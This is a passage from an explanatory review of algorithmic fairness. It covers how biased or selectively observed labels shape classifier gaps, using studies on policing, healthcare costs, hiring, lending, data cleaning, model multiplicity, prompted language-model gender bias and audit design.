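As the simulated bias grew, the model trained on people searched placed fewer Black pedestrians in the top half of predicted risk, while the other two models placed more there. The theory therefore works with real features and outcomes, but the simulated officers were programmed to follow its decision rule, so the test cannot show whether real officers do. Because the number of searches was kept constant, lowering the threshold for Black pedestrians also meant raising it for white pedestrians, which would raise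 their predictions and strengthen the reversal.

### What the reversal depends on

The reversal occurs whether prejudice leads to more searches of Black pedestrians or fewer hires of Black applicants. Suppose that among both white and Black job applicants, a third have a 10% chance of doing well, a third have a 30% chance and a third have a 50% chance. A manager hires white applicants whose chance is at least 20% and Black applicants whose chance is at least 45%. Then 40% of the white employees and 50% of the Black employees do well. A model trained on these employees overestimates both groups of applicants, but Black applicants more. By the same logic, if a college admits members of a group at a lower threshold, a model trained on its students' results will be less favourable to that group.

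Leaving race out of the classifier's features makes the result less predictable. If the other features reveal race perfectly, leaving it out has no effect. Otherwise, the effect depends on which pedestrians have similar features to the people subjected to extra searches. Suppose nearly all white pedestrians are in one neighbourhood and nearly all Black pedestrians are in another. If prejudice leads to extra searches of the few Black people in the mostly white neighbourhood, predicted risk falls there, which benefits mostly white people.

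The reversal still occurs if the officer's estimates contain random errors, provided the errors are independent of the person's behaviour and true outcome and meet a technical condition, which the normal distribution satisfies. It depends more on officers recording outcomes honestly. If officers left unrecorded 30% of the contraband they found on white pedestrians, the prediction for white pedestrians in the example would fall from 50% to 35%. That is below the 40% for Black pedestrians at τ = 0.20, so the model would then favour white pedestrians.

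Rambachan and Roth also assume that prejudice acts as a lower threshold. They acknowledge that false stereotypes, or less accurate judgements about one group, might lead to different results. Their theorem describes the best possible predictor with unlimited data, and assumes the data scientist does not correct for who was searched.

### Health costs as a measure of need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) provides the best-known evidence of a biased label. It examined commercial software used in American healthcare to select patients for extra help with complex health needs. The industry estimates that tools of this type cover about 200 million people a year. The software did not use race, and its label was the patient's medical costs in the following year.

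The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. Its averages show how the three gaps differed:

| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Active chronic conditions (need) | 1.20 | 1.90 |
| Yearly cost (label) | $7,540 | $8,442 |
| Percentile of risk score (prediction) | 50 | 52 |

Black patients had 58% more chronic conditions but only 12% higher costs, and the average scores were almost equal. Among patients with the same number of conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this to barriers such as transport and work, and to discrimination and mistrust in dealings with doctors. A patient who cannot get treatment costs little and so appears healthy, much as a person who was never searched is counted as innocent.

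The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the 97th percentile, above which patients qualified automatically, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8. Laboratory results also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

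Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing the healthiest white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models with the same features and different labels:

| Label | Black share of the highest-risk patients | Share of all costs these patients accounted for |
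|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients but made the model moderately worse at finding expensive patients. When the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

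Doctors made the final decision about many patients but corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Among patients with similar scores, choosing at random would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%.

The health data also show the limits of a more general proposal. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) finds that if only a biased label is available, the fairness criteria that can control the bias are those that ignore the label. In its lending experiments, these were equal selection rates and leaving out the group variable. The health software already left out race, so the second would have changed nothing. Equal selection rates correct a biased label only if the true gap between the groups is close to zero, and here they would have made matters worse by reducing Black patients'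 share of the programme from 17.7% to 11.9%, their share of the sample.

In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024), Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel study the choice of features in the same healthcare problem. With a biased label, an extra feature can improve predictions of the label while worsening predictions of the true outcome. For example, a feature that shows how easily someone can see a doctor may improve predictions of cost by making people with poor access look healthier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) found that 1,024 patient records were enough to identify cost as the more biased label.

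### Inconsistent recruiters

A classifier can inherit some of a recruiter's bias and still be less biased than the recruiter. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) explains how this can happen when the recruiter is inconsistent. In the paper's theoretical model, a recruiter repeatedly chooses between a stronger and a weaker type of candidate. The recruiter is prejudiced in favour of the weaker type, but random influences such as the weather or a sports result sometimes change the decision. The label is 1 if a candidate got an interview and passed it, and 0 otherwise, so the records count everyone who wasn't interviewed as a failure.

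Suppose 80% of the stronger candidates and 40% of the weaker ones would pass:

| How often the recruiter picks the stronger type | Stronger: picked and passed | Weaker: picked and passed | Type the model always picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 40% | Weaker |
| 30% | 24% | 28% | Weaker |
| 40% | 32% | 24% | Stronger |

A model trained on a perfectly consistent recruiter's decisions repeats them. If the recruiter picks the stronger type of candidate 30% of the time, the model does worse than the recruiter, because it never makes the recruiter's occasional good decisions. Once the recruiter picks the stronger type more than a third of the time, the records contain enough of that type's successes to outweigh the prejudice. If only 10% of the weaker candidates would pass, that threshold would fall to one time in nine, so large mistakes take fewer good decisions to correct than small ones.

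Even at 40%, the model scores the stronger type only 1.33 times as high as the weaker one, when the correct ratio is 2. The ratio would be right only if the recruiter chose completely at random. An earlier version, *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (2019), therefore describes the conditions for fully removing bias as extreme and unlikely in real data.

Cowgill also ran a field experiment at a large company that was hiring software engineers. The company trained an algorithm on past applications to predict who would receive an offer, then used it to score about 40,000 new applicants. Roughly 800 had an estimated chance of at least 10% of receiving an offer. A random half of these got an interview automatically, and the others went through the usual human screening. The interviewers did not know about the experiment.

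Candidates favoured only by the algorithm were 14% more likely to pass than those favoured by both the algorithm and the recruiters, and 18% more likely to accept an offer. The algorithm also led the company to hire more women, members of racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges and people without a referral. The experiment is strong evidence that a model trained on human decisions can improve on them, but there is weaker evidence that the recruiters' inconsistency was the reason. Cowgill's introduction reports that the largest gains came from candidates whom recruiters usually rejected but judged inconsistently, though the draft's section on the role of noise is blank.

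### Outcomes that nobody sees

Selective labels also make a model hard to evaluate. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that a test of bail predictions measures errors only among defendants judges released, and a test of credit scores measures them only among people banks approved.

Suppose a bank approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and 54 of the men and 36 of the women approved repay. The repayment rate among borrowers is 90% for both sexes, but nobody knows how many of the 40 men and 60 women the bank refused would have repaid. The share of all applicants who would repay could be anywhere from 54% to 94% for men and from 36% to 96% for women. The men's rate minus the women's could therefore be anywhere from −42 to 58 percentage points. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies what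 analysts can still infer from such data about the trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that having no gap between groups among accepted people does not guarantee that there is no gap in the population. Comparing true positive rates among accepted people is meaningless, because all of them received a positive decision.

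An analyst can fill in the missing outcomes with predictions, but this adds a distortion. With the men's term first:

estimated gap = true gap + (men's refusal rate × prediction error for refused men) − (women's refusal rate × prediction error for refused women)

Suppose the true gap is 0 and the predictions understate the repayment rate of refused applicants by 20 percentage points for both sexes. If the bank refuses 40% of men and 60% of women, the estimated gap is −0.08 + 0.12 = 0.04. Equal errors produce a gap here because the bank has to predict repayment for a larger share of women.

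### Retraining on a model's own decisions

Once a model is in use, its decisions affect the next set of training data. If a developer uses one model's predictions as the labels for the next, and the same people are classified each time, the error-bias identity applies in every round:

gap after k rounds = original label gap + sum of the error biases of the k models

An error bias of 0.02 in each of five rounds would therefore add 0.10 to the gap. But the gap can stop growing early. For example, the best rule for the programming course depended only on experience, so a second model trained on its decisions can copy them without error, and the gap stays at 0.40. The gap grows again only if later models make new errors in the same direction, perhaps because they have fewer features or too little data.

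Retraining on real outcomes corrects some errors and preserves others. Suppose 60% of a certain type of applicant would repay, and a bank lends only to types whose recorded repayment rate is at least 50%. If the early records are too optimistic, the bank keeps lending and learns the true rate. If the early recorded rate is below 50%, the bank stops lending and never finds out that it was wrong. The chance of this is 17% with ten early loans and about 2% with 100. Small groups tend to have fewer early loans, so their members are more likely to be refused because of a chance run of defaults.

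The same process can undo the reversal in the police example. At τ = 0.20, the model predicted a risk of 50% for white pedestrians and 40% for Black ones, so police using a 45% cut-off searched only white pedestrians. If they search another 300 of them, they find contraband on 90. The combined records now show 140 finds in 400 searches, and the white prediction falls to 35%. The Black prediction stays at 40% because there are no new searches to correct it. If the police later lower the cut-off to 38%, they will search only Black pedestrians, although the true rate is 30% in both groups. Those searches would begin to correct the Black prediction too.

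When people decide inconsistently, similar cases get different decisions, and a model can learn from these accidental experiments. Cowgill warns that replacing people with a model may eliminate this variation, because the model decides consistently. A second model trained on the first one's choices would have no such experiments to learn from.

The remedy is to explore deliberately by sometimes accepting people the model would reject. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020), in *Hiring as Exploration*, argue that ordinary hiring algorithms favour groups with proven records and give no weight to learning about others. Their own algorithm raises candidates' scores to reflect the chance that they are better than the records suggest. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) also recommends policies that give everyone some chance of acceptance.

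Valdrighi and colleagues combine exploration with limits on the estimated gap in repayment rates and on the distortion from filling in missing outcomes. If the estimated gap and the distortion are each at most half the permitted gap, the true gap does not exceed the permitted one. In partly simulated settings, their algorithm was about as fair and effective as one given every true label.

A bank that explores may be able to afford some extra defaults, but police would find it much harder to justify searching people at random. The few people accepted through exploration must also represent many others. If a bank accepts one in 50 applicants of a certain type, it gives each accepted applicant a weight of 50 when it estimates the repayment rate, so a single default can greatly change the estimate.

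## Can cleaner data or another model shrink the gap?

A developer who knows that the labels contain a gap can try to remove it before training. The developer can also train several models on the same labels and use the one with the smallest gap.

### Cleaning the data

Suppose again that a loan officer approved 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a label gap of 0.20. Developers have three main ways to clean these records:

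- Changing labels. A method called massaging ranks the applicants with a preliminary model and changes the labels of borderline cases. Here it would approve the ten most promising women whom the officer refused and refuse the ten least promising men whom he approved, so that 50 of each sex have label 1.
- Reweighing. Every record stays as it is, but some count for more in training.
- Altering features. The "disparate impact remover" changes feature values until both groups have the same distribution, while keeping the order of people within each group. A woman with the median income for women and a man with the median income for men would end up with the same figure.

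Reweighing gives each combination of group and label this weight:

weight = share of people in the group × share of people with the label / share of people with both

Approved women make up 20% of the applicants, so their weight is 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.2 = 1.25. Refused men also get 1.25, while approved men and refused women get 0.83. The 40 approved women then count as 50 people, and so do the 60 approved men.

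Cleaning the data is convenient because any learning algorithm can then be trained on it. *The more the merrier* (2025), a study of credit scoring, states the assumption behind this approach, that a classifier trained on unbiased data will not learn a discriminatory pattern. Zhang and colleagues describe a weaker assumption, that such a classifier is likely to be free of discrimination, and point out that no one had shown theoretically how likely.

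The programming course from the earlier example shows how the assumption can fail. Of 100 men and 100 women, 54 men and 46 women would finish, so changing the labels of four men and four women removes the gap in the labels. Before the change, 60 of the 100 applicants with experience had label 1. Afterwards, at least 56 of them do, and at most 44 of the 100 applicants without experience do. The most accurate rule still accepts everyone with experience and nobody else, so it accepts 70 men and 30 women and the prediction gap is still 0.40. Reweighing also leaves the prediction gap at 0.40, because it only lowers the share of experienced applicants with label 1 from 60% to 58%.

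### A test on simulated census data

Zhang and colleagues tested the assumption on their simulated population, where the label gap between men and women is 0.13. They removed the gap from the training labels by massaging and trained a decision tree. They then balanced the tree's errors by randomly flipping some of its predictions, with a different probability for each sex. For example, if a model makes ten more false positives than false negatives among 100 men and approves 50 of them, turning each approval into a refusal with probability 0.2 removes the excess on average.

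For comparison, they altered the features instead of the labels and balanced the errors in the same way. The table shows the average prediction gap in the population over 100 repetitions:

| People in training data | No cleaning | Labels changed | Labels changed, errors balanced | Features altered, errors balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.139 | 0.068 | 0.015 | 0.092 |
| 2,000 | 0.130 | 0.067 | 0.016 | 0.095 |
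| 10,000 | 0.138 | 0.061 | 0.013 | 0.107 |

Changing the labels reduced the label gap to 0.004 or less but only halved the prediction gap. Twenty times as much data hardly improved the result, so most of the remaining gap came from systematic errors rather than chance variation in the sample. Balancing the errors by random flipping brought the gap well below the target of 0.05, but this method requires knowing each applicant's sex and treats identical applicants differently. Zhang and colleagues do not report how much it reduced accuracy.

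The result for altered features is harder to interpret. The paper reports a gap of 0.001 or less for the altered training data, but a label gap depends only on labels and group membership, so altering features alone could not have removed it. Either the procedure also changed the labels or the gap was calculated in some other way.

### Why the guarantee covers only changed labels

The prediction gap among new applicants depends on their group membership, their features and the model's rule, but not on their labels. If a developer changes only the labels in the training data, the people in it still have the same kinds of features as future applicants. The model's prediction gap on the cleaned data is then a fair estimate of its gap among new applicants, and Theorem 1 of Zhang and colleagues bounds the difference.

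Even if the gap in the cleaned labels is zero, this prediction gap can still be large because it also includes the error bias, measured against those labels.

If the bank alters a feature such as income in the training data, the classifier's predictions on that data no longer indicate how it will treat new applicants, whose incomes are unaltered. The bank could alter new applicants' incomes too, but it would need to know each applicant's group.

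Zhang and colleagues also count reweighing among the methods that change more than the labels. If 40% of women are approved, and approved women earn 50,000 on average while refused women earn 30,000, the average income for all women is 38,000. Reweighing raises the approved share to 50% and the average income to 40,000 in the training data, but the women who apply next year will still earn about 38,000.

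They conclude that developers who want a guarantee should modify only the labels, which is stricter than their own mathematics requires. Their bound covers every candidate model at once, however the developer chose among them. A developer who has reweighed the data or altered the features can therefore run the finished model on the original records, measure its gap there and apply the same bound. But no method lets a developer infer a small gap in the predictions from the cleaned data alone.

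### Five algorithms on cleaned data

Liu and colleagues ran a similar test on their four data sets. Their cleaned labels were the predictions of another model, built with a method meant to remove the gap between men and women. They trained their usual five kinds of model on these labels and measured the gaps on the same people:

| Data | Gap in cleaned labels | Gaps of the five models | Error rates |
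|---|---|---|---|
| US incomes | 0.007 | 0.092 to 0.248 | 7% to 11% |
| Canadian incomes | 0.034 | 0.028 to 0.045 | 4% |
| German credit | 0.141 | 0 to 0.054 | 7% to 21% |
| US reoffending | 0.097 | 0.095 to 0.109 | 6% to 9% |

Error rates here measure how often a model disagrees with the cleaned labels. On the US income data, the gap reappeared in all five models. The Bayesian network had the largest gap. Its error rate was 11%, and those errors moved the gap by about three-quarters of the maximum possible for that many errors, given that women make up about a third of the data.

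One likely reason is that removing a gap requires treating men and women with similar features differently. Suppose the cleaned labels are positive for women with incomes above 30,000 and men with incomes above 50,000. A model that does not distinguish between the sexes must use one cut-off for both, so most of the original gap returns.

The German data went the other way. The cleaning had left a gap of 0.141, and every model shrank it. The decision tree's gap of exactly 0 probably means that it gave everyone the same answer, as it did on the original German data. (The paper gives it an error rate of 21% and a balanced accuracy of 0.34, which cannot both be right. Accuracy is a weighted average of the same two rates, so it could not exceed 68%.)

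Liu and colleagues take this as further evidence that a model's discrimination is independent of the discrimination in its data. But on the other two data sets, all ten models stayed within about 0.01 of the cleaned labels, which suggests otherwise.

These two papers refute the claim that clean data guarantees a fair model by providing several counterexamples. They cannot show how large a gap to expect elsewhere, because both use the same US census records and each tests only one way of changing the labels. Both also reduce every feature to two values, which removes information that might have prevented some of the errors.

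### Newer comparisons

In a benchmark of cleaning methods, Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*, include two more elaborate ones. "Optimised pre-processing" makes random changes to both features and labels while limiting how far any record moves. "Learned fair representations" replaces each record with a summary that reveals as little as possible about the person's group. These are the label gaps before and after cleaning:

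| Method | US incomes | COMPAS reoffending data | German credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.195 | 0.135 | 0.075 |
| Reweighing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Altered features | 0.195 | 0.135 | 0.075 |
| Optimised pre-processing | 0.050 | 0.054 | 0.052 |
| Learned fair representations | 0.043 | 0.008 | 0 |

The first two results for the standard methods follow from how the methods are defined. Reweighing sets the gap to zero, and altering features cannot change it. Oldfield and colleagues take the unchanged gap as a sign that altering features does little, but a measure that ignores features cannot detect any benefit from altering them.

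The small gaps for learned representations are a form of masking, because the method gave almost everyone the same label. Of the 5,278 people in the COMPAS data, the number with label 1 fell from 2,795 to 161. In the German data, all 1,000 applicants ended up with label 1. A developer who looked only at the gap would choose this method over optimised pre-processing, which left the overall share of favourable labels almost unchanged.

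Oldfield and colleagues then trained a logistic regression on the reweighed income data and tried every threshold from 0.01 to 0.99. Reweighing brought the prediction gap closer to zero at most thresholds and left balanced accuracy about the same. This is more encouraging than the results for massaging, though it covers only one model and one data set.

*Where to Intervene?* (2026) tests the same methods on synthetic records, which a program generates with added noise so that nobody can trace them to a real person. The noise widened some gaps. Reweighing corrected much of this widening and of the original gap, with some loss of accuracy, and was consistently more effective than altering features. Of the three methods, learned representations changed the data the most and led to the smallest prediction gaps, often close to zero. *The more the merrier* adds that altering features greatly reduces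 how well any classifier can predict, because it removes all information about the group from the features, including what is relevant to repayment.

Developers can also add new examples, as in the experiment with English learners' science answers, where the benefit varied from question to question.

### Why equally accurate models have different gaps

Two models with the same accuracy can be wrong about different people. Researchers call a group of models with nearly equal accuracy a Rashomon set, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

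Reversing decisions near the threshold changes the gap with the fewest added errors. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* starts from the most accurate classifier and calculates how reversing its decision about one person changes the expected number of errors. If that person has probability p of label 1, the reversal adds |2p − 1| expected errors, which is 0.02 at p = 0.51 and 0.98 at p = 0.99. In both cases, the gap changes by 1 divided by the size of the person's group.

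Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for loans, and the model refuses 50 women who each have a 48% chance of repaying. Accepting all 50 adds 50 × 0.04 = 2 expected errors, or 0.2 percentage points, and moves the gap by 0.10 in women's favour. In the programming course, everyone was further from the threshold, with a 60% or a 40% chance of finishing, so each reversed decision adds 0.2 expected errors. Removing the gap of 0.40 takes 40 reversals and raises the error rate by four percentage points.

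This also gives an efficient way to find the fairest set of decisions for a given loss of accuracy. An algorithm ranks the decisions in each group by how much accuracy would be lost by reversing them. It then reverses approvals in the favoured group and refusals in the other, starting with those that lose the least accuracy, until it has closed the gap or reached the permitted loss. Closing the gap reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point on German credit data and a large set of US health records, and by slightly more than two points on US income data.

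Choosing at random from the same set of models worked much less well. The best result came from the German data, where a developer could cut the gap by 46% by giving up two percentage points of accuracy and taking a model fairer than 97.5% of those sampled.

These figures show what is possible in theory. The algorithm treats any list of yes-or-no decisions as a model, including lists that no ordinary training method would produce. It also uses each person's group, and lawyers disagree about when US law allows that. The true probabilities are unknown, so the paper estimated them with a logistic regression. Repeating the analysis with boosted trees made no notable difference.

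### How much the gap varies in practice

Ordinary retraining produces a smaller range of models. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, measured it by training 5,000 models of each type on random parts of a sample of 3,000 people, then repeating this for 45 samples. The gaps are between white people and everyone else, with standard deviations in brackets, followed by average accuracy:

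| Type of model | US incomes | Employment in Alabama | Mortgages in New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.098 (0.010), 82.4% | 0.073 (0.015), 78.0% | 0.300 (0.021), 73.4% |
| Random forest | 0.060 (0.013), 81.8% | 0.032 (0.014), 81.0% | 0.192 (0.052), 74.8% |
| Boosted trees | 0.109 (0.013), 82.1% | 0.063 (0.013), 80.8% | 0.194 (0.013), 78.0% |

Across 225,000 models, the largest and smallest gaps for the same type of model were often about 20 percentage points apart, while accuracy usually varied by less than five. Judging by the standard deviations, though, retraining a model once would typically change its gap by only one or two points, except for random forests on the mortgage data.

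Changing the type of model often mattered more than cleaning the data. On US incomes, random forests had just over half the gap of boosted trees and were only 0.3 points less accurate. On the mortgage data, boosted trees were more accurate than logistic regression and much closer to parity.

### When to stop searching

Companies have a reason to look for a model with a smaller gap, because they can lose a US discrimination case if a less discriminatory alternative was available. According to *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025), courts have sometimes required defendants to make a reasonable search for one. Regulators have not settled how much a company must spend. The US housing department stressed in 2020 that companies need not accept "materially greater costs", then said in 2023 that some extra cost does not rule out an alternative.

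Hays and colleagues propose a stopping rule. A company decides what one more model costs and what a given reduction in the gap is worth, and keeps training until the expected reduction no longer justifies the cost. It does not know the expected reduction, but can calculate an upper limit after t models:

expected reduction from one more model ≤ smallest gap so far × [1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))]

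The term in square brackets limits the chance that the next model beats all the earlier ones. If it does, it can improve on the smallest gap so far by at most the size of that gap, because the gap cannot fall below zero. With probability 1 − δ, the limit holds at every step, so the company can check it after each model and stop whenever it likes. With δ = 0.05, the term in brackets is 0.44 after 10 models, 0.074 after 100 and 0.010 after 1,000. If the smallest gap after 100 models is 0.05, one more model should reduce it by at most 0.0037 on average.

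This limit is cautious because it has to cover even companies whose first 100 models were unusually bad. The average chance that the next model beats 100 earlier ones is only 1 in 101. In the experiments, the rule typically trained tens of models more than necessary. The actual gain per model had fallen to hundredths of a percentage point after about 60 models, and in several cases after fewer than ten. Cost was no obstacle at this scale, since the computing for about four million models came to about $165.

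The guarantee is weaker when the company has to estimate each gap from limited data. The model with the smallest measured gap got that result partly by luck, and the proof assumes that this luck does not shrink as the search goes on. In the experiments, the limit should have failed in at most 5% of searches, but it failed in 38% for random forests on the employment data and in none for ordinary models on the mortgage data. Hays and colleagues attribute the failures to their artificial set-up and expect the assumption to hold in practice, but they have not tested that. They also expect models to vary less with the much larger data sets that lenders use, which would leave less to gain from a search.

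### Does the smaller gap last?

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, tested whether a model chosen for its small gap also has a small gap on new people. They trained 10,000 models of each type. They then repeatedly drew up to 100 of them, picked the one with the smallest gap on one set of people, and measured its gap on another set. The table compares the chosen model with the average model on US income data. Utility is the true positive rate minus a multiple of the false positive rate.

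| Type of model | Change in gap | Change in utility | How often the choice was still the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | −0.045 | −0.011 | 73% |
| Logistic regression | −0.017 | −0.019 | 64% |
| Random forest, new training samples | −0.010 | +0.012 | 37% |
| Random forest, new random seeds | −0.006 | +0.013 | 30% |

All four reductions in the gap were statistically significant. The random forests also became more useful, so there was no trade-off. On the German data, with 1,000 people and a small gap to begin with, none of the reductions was significant. The chosen model was still the best only 0.4% to 1.8% of the time, about as often as a random pick from the 100 would be.

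Even a company that searches honestly will therefore often reject a model that later turns out to have a smaller gap. Laufer and colleagues conclude that punishing companies for this, as some legal scholars have suggested, may be unwise.

They also show why a court cannot rely on measurements alone. A plaintiff could propose a rule that approves only the people with label 1 in the company's old data, plus everyone who has applied since. The rule has perfect accuracy on the old data and no gap on the new data, but no lender could use it. They propose counting an alternative only if a court can reasonably expect it to be as accurate, and clearly less discriminatory, on people outside the existing data.

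Companies may defend a gap as necessary for accuracy, and Laufer and colleagues calculate when it is. If false positives and false negatives are equally bad, and the two groups are equal in size with label 1 rates of 60% and 40%, decisions as accurate as the model's but with no gap exist whenever the model's TPR − FPR is at most 0.8. Few real models exceed that. The calculation shows that an alternative exists but doesn't help a company find it, because it uses everyone's true outcome, which the company does not know in advance. Finding the least discriminatory alternative is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. If the company knows the true probabilities, though, an efficient method can come as close to that alternative as the company likes.

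*Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) points out that a plaintiff usually needs the company's model or much of its training data to find an alternative. Methods that need neither generally assume that the model uses a few simple features, so they don't work for systems that read free text.

Selective labels also make it harder to compare the accuracy of two lending models. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) provide a method for this case in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*. It assumes that, among people with the same recorded features, selection was unrelated to the outcome. The police officer who notices how a pedestrian behaves would violate that assumption.

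### Pretrained language models

Many developers now write a prompt for a language model that a company has already trained on a vast amount of text, instead of training their own model. They cannot clean that text, but they can choose the worked examples in the prompt.

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, tested whether this choice changes a model's gender bias. They used 3,160 sentences that each mention two occupations and a pronoun, such as one in which a flutist asks a drummer whether "she" liked a piece of music. The model must decide whom the pronoun refers to, and the grammar settles the answer in only half the sentences. For each of 40 occupations, the researchers measured how often the model chose it when the pronoun was male, then subtracted how often it did so when the pronoun was female. This difference resembles a prediction gap, with the pronoun's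 gender as the group.

In four models from the Llama, Mistral and Falcon families, the pattern of bias across occupations hardly changed when the researchers switched from plain text completion to a question in a prompt. The correlation was at least 0.94. They then gave Llama 3 8B, the smaller of the two Llama models, between 20 and 100 examples:

| Examples in the prompt | Average size of bias | Correlation with original pattern | Accuracy |
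|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% | 0.98 | 94.9% |
| 100 that fit stereotypes | 30.6% | 0.97 | 96.9% |
| 100 that contradict stereotypes | 20.6% | 0.92 | 90.5% |
| 100 mixed or neutral | 18.3% | 0.91 | 83.1% |
| 100 that contradict stereotypes, mostly about the most biased occupations | 15.1% | 0.91 | 88.7% |

The correlation never fell below 0.90, which Sivakumar and colleagues take as evidence that bias carries over from the pretrained model. But a high correlation doesn't show that the bias stayed the same size, since the correlation would be 1 even if every occupation's bias fell by half. The best set of examples cut the average bias by almost half and lowered accuracy by six percentage points on the sentences with a definite answer.

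Earlier studies found little connection between a language model's bias before and after adaptation. Most retrained older models such as BERT instead of prompting newer ones, and they often measured the two biases differently, which could hide a connection.

Direct instructions sometimes worked better than examples. When the prompt stated that most people in each occupation were of the sex that contradicts the stereotype, the average bias of Llama 3 8B fell to 9.3% and its accuracy rose slightly. The pattern partly reversed, with a correlation of −0.47. With "all" instead of "most", the statement almost completely reversed the pattern in the larger Llama model, with a correlation of −0.80. The same statement left Falcon's correlation at 0.87. A developer therefore has to test each combination of model and prompt. These four models are also much older and weaker than the ones companies use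 now.

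## What should an audit examine?

An auditor can examine the records a model learned from, the decisions it makes, or both. By the error-bias identity, the prediction gap is the label gap plus the error bias. An auditor can therefore measure only the label gap from the records alone and only the prediction gap from the decisions alone.

Two invented banks show what each kind of audit can miss:

| | Label gap | Error bias | Prediction gap |
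|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Bank | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Southern Bank | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0 |

An auditor who saw only Northern's records would find no gap, although its model approves men more often than women. Checking only the decisions of Southern's model would also reveal no gap, although the loan officer in its training records approved men far more often than women. If Southern later trains a more accurate model on those records, much of the gap is likely to return.

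An audit of the training data can support a conclusion about a model only if the auditor also knows how often the model errs in each group, because those error rates limit how much the gap between groups in the model's predictions can differ from the gap in the data.

After the training data is cleaned, the auditor must measure both the label gap and the error bias again because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, changing the data also changes the error bias of any model trained on it.

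### Five steps

The identity suggests this order of work:

1. Find out what the labels record, and whose outcomes are missing.
2. Measure the label gap among people like those the model will affect.
3. Measure the prediction gap for the same people, at the threshold the organisation really uses.
4. Split the change into each group's false positives and false negatives, as shares of the whole group.
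5. Repeat the measurements within subgroups.

An audit should first examine what the labels mean, because if they record biased decisions, some of the model's "errors" may be corrections. It should also test the model on people who were not in its training data.

The auditor must also decide where the system begins and ends. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audits the hiring service of Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency. Its staff turn an employer's requirements into search terms, search for candidates on a commercial platform called TalentClue, and choose a shortlist by hand. Each stage can widen the gap between groups. If one group's selection rate is 0.9 times the other's at each of three successive stages, every stage passes the four-fifths test, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73, which fails.

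The Barcelona audit also shows why an audit should examine subgroups. It covered about 497,000 records from 2017 to 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy, and found no statistically significant difference between women and men overall. But for jobs with mid-range salaries, women's shortlisting rate was 0.786 times men's. Non-binary candidates were less than a third as likely as men to be shortlisted, although this estimate rests on only 285 cases. The records included no candidates aged 55 or over, although people of that age make up 15.6% of the city's labour force. The auditors could not have discovered this absence by comparing selection rates within the records.

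Some subgroup findings are noise, so an auditor who finds a badly treated subgroup should check whether the finding holds up in another sample. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, tested methods for reducing bias on US census data. When a method narrowed a gap by race or by sex, the result for combinations of race and sex got worse in 69.9% of cases. The same happened in 55.0% of cases when Tomar compared two runs of ordinary training that differed only in their random seed, which also affected the sample of people.

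### A worked audit

Suppose a bank audits a loan model on 1,000 men and 1,000 women who applied last year and whose records were not used in training. The labels are a loan officer's decisions, so the audit can show whether the model's decisions are more unequal than the officer's, but not whether either set of decisions was correct.

| | Men | Women | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer approved (label 1) | 500 | 400 | 0.10 |
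| False positives | 50 | 20 | +0.03 |
| False negatives | 30 | 60 | +0.03 |
| Model approved (prediction 1) | 520 | 360 | 0.16 |

The model widens the gap between men's and women's approval rates from 0.10 to 0.16. Half of the increase comes from wrongly approving more men than women, and half from wrongly refusing more women than men.

The model is wrong about 80 men and 80 women, so it is 92% accurate for both, but its mistakes mostly help men and hurt women.

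The ratio of women's approval rate to men's falls from 400/500 = 0.80 in the officer's decisions to 360/520 = 0.69 in the model's. The officer's decisions just meet the four-fifths benchmark, and the model's fall well short of it.

Splitting the errors also helps the bank choose a remedy. If it corrected the 60 false negatives among women, the gap would return to 0.10 and the ratio would rise to 420/520 = 0.81. Correcting the 50 false positives among men instead would leave almost the same gap, 0.11, but a ratio of only 360/470 = 0.77. The bank could start by reading the files of the 60 women to see what they have in common. Perhaps many of them took a career break that the model treats as unemployment.

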